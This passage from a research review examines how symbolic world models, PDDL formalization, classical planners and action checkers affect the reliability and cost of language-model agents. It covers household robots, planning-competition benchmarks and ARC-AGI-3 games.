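Even perfect rules give wrong answers when the record of the state is wrong, and some of these errors arise in translating text into that record. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, the models write only the problem file, from a text that states every fact. Before training on correct examples, 76.3% of the files from Llama 3.1 8B could be read, but a planner could solve only 9.7% of those, although every task had a solution. In a typical failure in a delivery task, the file named the package, truck, starting point and destination correctly but omitted the road between two places, so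 the truck could not leave. After training, the planner could solve 80.1% of the readable files.

A robot has to get these facts from images, and this step caused most of the remaining failures of Albinhassan and colleagues' household agent. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL images, a goal in English and a correct PDDL domain file. Each model wrote the problem file, and the planner Fast Downward searched for a plan. They tested an existing set of simulated Blocksworld problems and two new sets. One new set has 102 problems with real coloured blocks. Each problem is shown in four photos from a camera on a robot arm, and some photos are blurred or have blocks partly hidden. The other new set has 150 household tasks with several images each.

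Every problem file was valid PDDL, so all the failures came from the files' content. The models left out true facts more often than they added false ones. In one of the five set-ups, 89% of the starting facts that GPT-5.2 listed were true, but it listed only 80% of the true facts. For a block standing alone on the table, the models often wrote only one of the two facts needed, (ontable x) and (clear x), where (clear x) means that nothing is on top of x.

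PDDL treats absent facts as false, so omitting (clear x) amounts to stating that something is on top of block x. Picking up a block requires it to be clear, so the planner finds no plan. This failure is visible before the robot moves. An invented fact does more damage, because the planner can build a plan on it and the mistake appears only when the robot tries to carry it out.

Qwen3-VL had more trouble identifying relations between objects, such as which block is on which, than naming the objects or translating the goal. GPT-5.2 had largely closed this gap on the simpler problems but still struggled with complex scenes shown from several angles. Asking the model to describe the scene in words first helped Qwen3-VL but not GPT-5.2, and used about twice as many tokens. He and colleagues found that, even with these errors, having the model write a problem file for a planner worked better in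 all three sets than asking it for a plan directly.

### A robot planner for incomplete records

If the record of known facts is incomplete, a system can let the language model act until the planner has enough facts to plan. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera et al., 2025) describes such a system, SCLPlan, and reports tests in simulation and on a Spot robot. An engineer writes the PDDL rules, and a language model translates the task into a goal. At every step, a classical planner looks for a complete plan from the known facts to the goal. If it finds none, the language model proposes the next action. A checker compares this action with the rules and, if a precondition is unmet, inserts the actions needed to meet it where it can.

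Byrd and colleagues tested the parts separately. Their results cover 134 ALFWorld tasks, 16 harder simulated tasks, and 10 tasks attempted by the robot.

| Method | ALFWorld, GPT-4o mini | Harder tasks, GPT-4o | Spot robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 35.1% | 31.2% | 5 of 10 |
| With the checker | 81.3% | 75.0% | 7 of 10 |
| With the checker and classical planner | 99.3% | 93.8% | 10 of 10 |
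| Classical planner only | – | – | 3 of 10 |

With the checker in place, 26.2% of GPT-4o mini's proposals in ALFWorld were invalid, and the checker repaired 53.1% of those. The classical planner eventually found a complete plan for 97% of the tasks, so the language model mostly had to find the objects. The harder tasks have no ready-made action for heating or cleaning, so the agent has to work out, for example, that it can rinse a pan by putting it in the sink and turning on the tap. On these tasks, the planner almost never found a complete plan, and the language model proposed about two-thirds of the actions.

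In one task, a robot was told to put a blue bag next to a traffic cone and given the hint that a person nearby knew something about the bag. That person would hand it over only in exchange for a drink. The classical planner alone failed because the record didn't contain the bag's location and nobody could have written the exchange into the rules beforehand. All three versions with a language model succeeded. The difference between 7 and 10 successes on the robot could be due to chance, but the difference between 3 and 10 is unlikely to be.

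This design handles missing facts better than false ones. If a fact is missing, the planner finds no plan and the language model takes over. But if a fact is false, the planner may find a complete plan that depends on it, and the system uses that plan instead of the language model's suggestion. A false rule is also a problem, because the checker applies it to everything the language model proposes.

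### Finding out which part is wrong

When ALFWorld rejects "take potato 1 from fridge 1", the symbolic model's rule for taking objects may lack the precondition open(fridge), or the rule may be correct but the model may wrongly list the door as open. ALFWorld gives the same reply in both cases, but the repairs differ. The agent can correct a wrong fact about one fridge by looking again, whereas a wrong rule affects every fridge in every task until someone corrects it.

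Mistaking a perception error for a rule error can do lasting damage. Suppose a camera mistakes a heavy pan for a light one, and the robot fails to lift it. A system that attributes the failure to its rules might add a precondition that forbids lifting light pans, which would block a useful action in every later task. LODGE mostly avoids this problem because it reads the state directly from the simulator, so a mismatch must come from the rules, the plan or the choice of skill. A robot that relies on a camera can't rule out perception errors this way, but it can look from a second angle or retry the action before it changes a rule.

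False preconditions are the hardest errors to find from experience. A missing precondition leads to a failed action, which is evidence against the rule, but a false precondition keeps the agent from attempting the action, so no evidence appears. The agent may keep taking a longer route without anyone noticing, or report that a task is impossible when it isn't. To find such an error, the system has to try some actions that its rules forbid. In a simulator, this wastes one step, but on a robot, the engineer may have forbidden the action for safety.

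## Does grounding still help as language models improve?

A false rule in the world model does more harm when the language model would have chosen correctly without it. The case for a symbolic world model may therefore weaken as language models improve, and researchers disagree about how much.

One view is that action checkers, planners and simulators are temporary aids that make up for abilities weak models lack, so each new generation needs them less. The other is that they will keep making agents more reliable and less expensive to run, because a program that applies exact rules takes little compute and is easy to inspect, and better language models are also better at writing such programs.

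In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished almost every held-out ARC-AGI-3 game without an external simulator, while keeping notes in its own symbolic shorthand. Gary Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this "vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Someone who favours direct policies could reply that nobody had to build the symbolic part.

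### Frontier models against classical planners

Kambhampati and colleagues based much of their case for external verifiers on language models' poor results in classical planning, which have since improved. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested language models on eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs. They generated 45 new problems per domain to reduce the risk that the models had seen them in training. Some were far larger than those in earlier tests, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld.

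Each model received the PDDL domain and problem files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but no tools. VAL checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, however long. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. In a second round, the researchers replaced every name in the files with a random string, much as in Mystery Blocksworld.

| Solver | Solved, original names (of 360) | Solved, random names |
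|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (a standard planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (2023 winner, speed track) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (2023 winner, any-valid-plan track) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best planner on the original files and almost matched it on the disguised ones. Its reasoning text shows that it often recognised four of the disguised domains from their structure, for example identifying a box-pushing grid as Sokoban. Recognition doesn't seem to explain why it coped so well with the disguise, because it lost seven problems across those four domains and seven across the four it never recognised.

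These models all had the formal rules, so the result concerns search, not knowledge of the environment. It weakens the argument for leaving search to a planner, but it doesn't show that a language model could plan without the rules, which an agent in an unfamiliar house would not have.

The planners and the language models also had different strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 problems in Childsnack, a sandwich-making domain, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In Rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Running both and keeping any plan that VAL accepted would have solved at least 279 of the 360 problems, the sum of the better solver's score in each domain.

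### Single steps and whole searches

The overall scores hide a difference between kinds of planning ability, at least in smaller models. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about formal planning problems. They then used a statistical method from educational testing to infer the models' hidden abilities from patterns of right and wrong answers.

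Two abilities explained most of the pattern. With larger models and longer reasoning, models were better at judging single steps, such as which actions are applicable now and what state follows. Their ability to reason about the whole set of possible states, such as whether any sequence of actions can ever make a given fact true, changed little.

Huang and colleagues then tried to help Qwen3.5 27B with questions about whether a state could be reached. It answered 56.9% correctly by reasoning alone. When it wrote a program to list the reachable states, its accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program encoded or enumerated the problem incorrectly. Accuracy rose to 70.0% with a correct and complete list in the prompt, but a list altered to support the wrong answer reduced it to well below its accuracy without a list.

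An action checker supplies the single-step ability, and a search program supplies the other. If the same pattern held everywhere, checkers would lose their value before search programs as models grow. But the study did not include the largest commercial models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that some of them have learned to search as well.

### Which parts of a code world model help

ARC-AGI-3 tests what the planning competition left out, because its games come without rules. In July, to find out which parts of the agent from May mattered, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of a simpler agent. Each one adds a requirement to the one before:

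- **Textual.** The agent keeps a written description of how it thinks the game works.
- **Executable.** It also maintains a program that simulates the game and plans moves, organised however it likes.
- **Simplification.** It also receives regular prompts to replace special cases in the program with general rules.
- **Verification.** The program must also have a fixed structure and reproduce every recorded frame exactly. The agent gets ready-made programs that replay its past moves and report any mismatch.

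Each version played the 25 public games once with GPT-5.4 and once with GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort, "high" and the greater "xhigh". These are the average scores:

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
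| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The choice of model and effort affected the score more than the design did. Averaged over the four versions, the score rose from 34.4% in the weakest setting to 72.5% in the strongest. Within a setting, the best and worst versions were 5 to 14 points apart.

Verification ranked first in all four settings, beating simplification by 0.62 to 8.56 points. Just having to maintain a program was less useful. With GPT-5.5, the textual agent beat the executable one at both effort levels, and Rodionov suggests that writing the simulator took effort away from playing. Simplification helped in three settings and hurt in the weakest one, possibly because an agent that hasn't yet understood the game can damage a half-correct program by rewriting it.

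Each version played each game only once, so luck affects the margins. At the strongest setting, the verification agent scored 4.8% on one game where the textual agent scored 90.6%. One such game shifts a 25-game average by more than three points, and the verification agent led by only 2.3. The consistent ranking is better evidence for verification than the size of any one lead.

Verification was also expensive. Rodionov counted tokens weighted by their price, so that cached input counts for much less than output:

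| Model and effort | Textual (millions) | Verification (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 81.3 | 147.7 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 97.7 | 204.0 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 63.2 | 205.1 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 68.2 | 222.1 | 3.3 |

Switching to a better model could be a cheaper way to improve results than adding verification. The textual agent with GPT-5.5 at high effort scored 58.9%, while the verification agent with GPT-5.4 at xhigh scored 53.7% and used more than three times as many weighted tokens. GPT-5.5's tokens cost twice as much, but at list prices its run would still have been about 40% cheaper.

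All four agents had a command line and Python. The textual agent could write a short script at any time and reuse it later from the conversation. The experiment therefore measures the value of requiring an agent to maintain a simulator, and gives little evidence about how an agent would do without code. It can also be hard to take code away from a capable agent. When Wu (2026) tested a similar system in *Kepler* and removed the modelling software for a control group, the agents rebuilt it.

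### The follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol

Rodionov then ran the textual and verification agents with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both agents received the same updates, including a prompt to rethink after many failed actions on one level, so their results can be compared with each other but not directly with the earlier runs.

| Effort | Agent | Score | Unfinished levels (of 183) | Actions | Weighted tokens (millions) |
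|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xhigh | Textual | 92.3% | 5 | – | 32.3 |
| xhigh | Verification | 99.0% | 0 | 8,347 | 90.8 |
| max | Textual | 96.0% | 0 | 10,111 | 30.6 |
| max | Verification | 98.8% | 0 | 7,758 | 103.5 |

At maximum effort, both agents finished every level with far fewer actions than the human baseline of 17,135. Rodionov concludes that, for this model on these games, an agent doesn't need any of the three added requirements. The verification agent still scored higher, and it reached every level at the lower effort setting. Its lead shrank from 6.6 points to 2.8 as effort increased, but scores were so close to 100% that there was little room for a larger lead.

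The public games may no longer separate good designs from bad ones. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after the games became public, so its training data may include them, although Rodionov hid the benchmark's name and the games' real names. Wu's system scored 100% on all 25 games with Claude Opus 5, but Wu discarded an earlier perfect run because the games' source code had leaked to the agent. *Memento 3* (2026) argues that finishing the public set cannot show how much a world model contributes by itself, and calls for held-out games, repeated runs and comparisons that account for the reasoning budget.

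### Held-out games

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, holds official tests on unpublished games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on these games rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

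GPT-6 Astra played in two set-ups, neither of which includes a simulator or a planner, so it acted as a direct policy. In the standard set-up, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the system condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. At maximum effort with the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

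The notes partly met the definition of a symbolic world model, because anyone could read the state and some of the rules from them. In a game with rotating and extending parts, the entry "L8: hub q2 (8↓)" recorded the level and the position of a rotating hub. Other entries listed the coordinates of each control and an ordered plan of moves. But the model scored 37 points lower with only its notes to rely on than it did with its private reasoning, which outsiders cannot read.

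Lost memory caused much of the poor performance of earlier models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Rodionov's textual agent, which used the same model with written notes, files and Python, reached 96.0%. The two tests differ in other ways, but together they suggest that memory and the freedom to run code help much more than a simulator that the agent must maintain.

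ARC Prize also let GPT-6 Astra run code through a system called PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, the model built a code world model, though nobody had told it to do so for that game. It wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third for the patrols, and checked their predictions against its observations.

More recent models show the same gap between set-ups in the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December, as reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2%.

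### Cost

Planning with formal rules and search can take very little compute once the rules are written. The planners in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues ran on a single processor core and typically solved a problem within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Writing the rules can also take little compute. *TESS* (2026), a planning system for household-type tasks, has GPT-4.1 write the preconditions and effects of every action in one call, then reuses them for the whole experiment. The prompt includes a description of the environment and some of the simulator's rules, so the model does not have to discover them.

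When the agent has to discover the rules, an explicit model can use more tokens than it saves, as Rodionov's token counts show. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes a compromise in which a coding agent gets a complete, searchable log of its moves but is not told to build a simulator. The system scored within 2 to 4 points of the strongest earlier system on the public games while using a sixth to a quarter as many tokens. One of its agents still wrote a script to replay the log and test its model of the game.

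Prices vary too much to rank the methods reliably by cost. Wu puts the cost of all 25 public games at $778, or about $31 per game, for a system that maintains and checks an executable model. ARC Prize spent about $18,800 on GPT-6 Astra's best run, which is about $340 per game if it covers all 55 held-out games. The models and the games differ, and nearly all of Wu's tokens came from a cache at a much lower price. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted.

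Whether grounding is worthwhile also depends on how much an extra action matters. At maximum effort, Rodionov's verification agent took 23% fewer actions than the textual one but used 3.4 times as many tokens. That is usually not worthwhile in a computer game, where an extra action uses almost no resources. It could be worthwhile for a robot, because each extra action takes several seconds and may break something.

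### Small models

Smaller models have more to gain from an explicit world model. With the full system of Albinhassan and colleagues, the smallest model beat a much larger direct policy, and RPMS added twice as many percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B as for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But RPMS removed about 37% of Llama's failures and 89% of Sonnet's, so a shrinking gain in points doesn't necessarily mean that grounding is becoming useless.

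A small language model may be unable to write its own explicit world model. Qwen3.5 27B did worse with its own programs than with none, and GPT-5.4 at high effort gained nothing from having to maintain a simulator. Such models seem to need rules from a person or a stronger model, or at least a check that exposes their mistakes. Verification raised GPT-5.4's score by 5 and 13 points over textual notes in Rodionov's two settings.

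The official ARC-AGI-3 competition tests this kind of agent. Entrants must use open models and play undisclosed games without internet access (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026). In June, a small language model that plays by writing and running Python won the competition's first milestone prize (ARC Prize, 2026). Tufa Labs, the team behind it, later won the final competition with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal.

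*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, built on an open model with 176 billion parameters and compressed to fit on one graphics card. The agent tests a guess about the rules with a few moves, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits a combination of many design and training choices, so we can't tell from the score how much the saved rules contributed.

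### Unfamiliar rules

Until recently, unfamiliar rules were a strong reason to use an explicit world model. Claude 3 Opus failed at Blocksworld when the names were disguised. But Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer problems under a similar disguise, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of nearly every held-out game by playing.

Both tests use worlds with definite, unchanging rules. Marcus thinks the key question is how robust GPT-6 Astra's ability to build symbolic models is, and expects many problems in open-ended tasks. An agent learning how a sticky drawer or a half-hidden object behaves can't rely on one observation per rule, and high scores in puzzle games don't show how well it would do at that.

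There are also rules an agent shouldn't discover by trial. A robot could learn that a glass shelf breaks under a heavy pan by putting the pan on it, but the owner would prefer to state the rule beforehand. Rules about permission should also be stated, because a cupboard the robot must never open may open as easily as any other. Written rules remain useful in these cases however well the model learns from experience.

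### Guarantees

Even the best language model in the planning comparison failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to reject invalid plans. Language models also do not guarantee the shortest plan, and the researchers note that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when a task requires the shortest plan.

Replaying past observations does not give the same protection because, as Rodionov points out, a program that matches every recorded frame may still be wrong about a situation the agent has not yet met. A guarantee requires rules known to be correct. Such rules are easy to write for a board game, possible for a warehouse robot with a fixed set of skills, and unrealistic for most of what happens in a home.

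As language models propose fewer invalid actions, a checker's own errors matter more. Suppose a checker catches every invalid action but wrongly blocks 1% of valid ones. If 0.2% of an agent's proposals are invalid, as in the best chess results, the checker blocks about five valid actions for every invalid one. If 12% are invalid, it blocks about 14 invalid actions for every valid one. A stronger language model therefore needs a more accurate checker, and a developer who cannot supply one may do better to have the checker warn the agent instead of blocking its actions.
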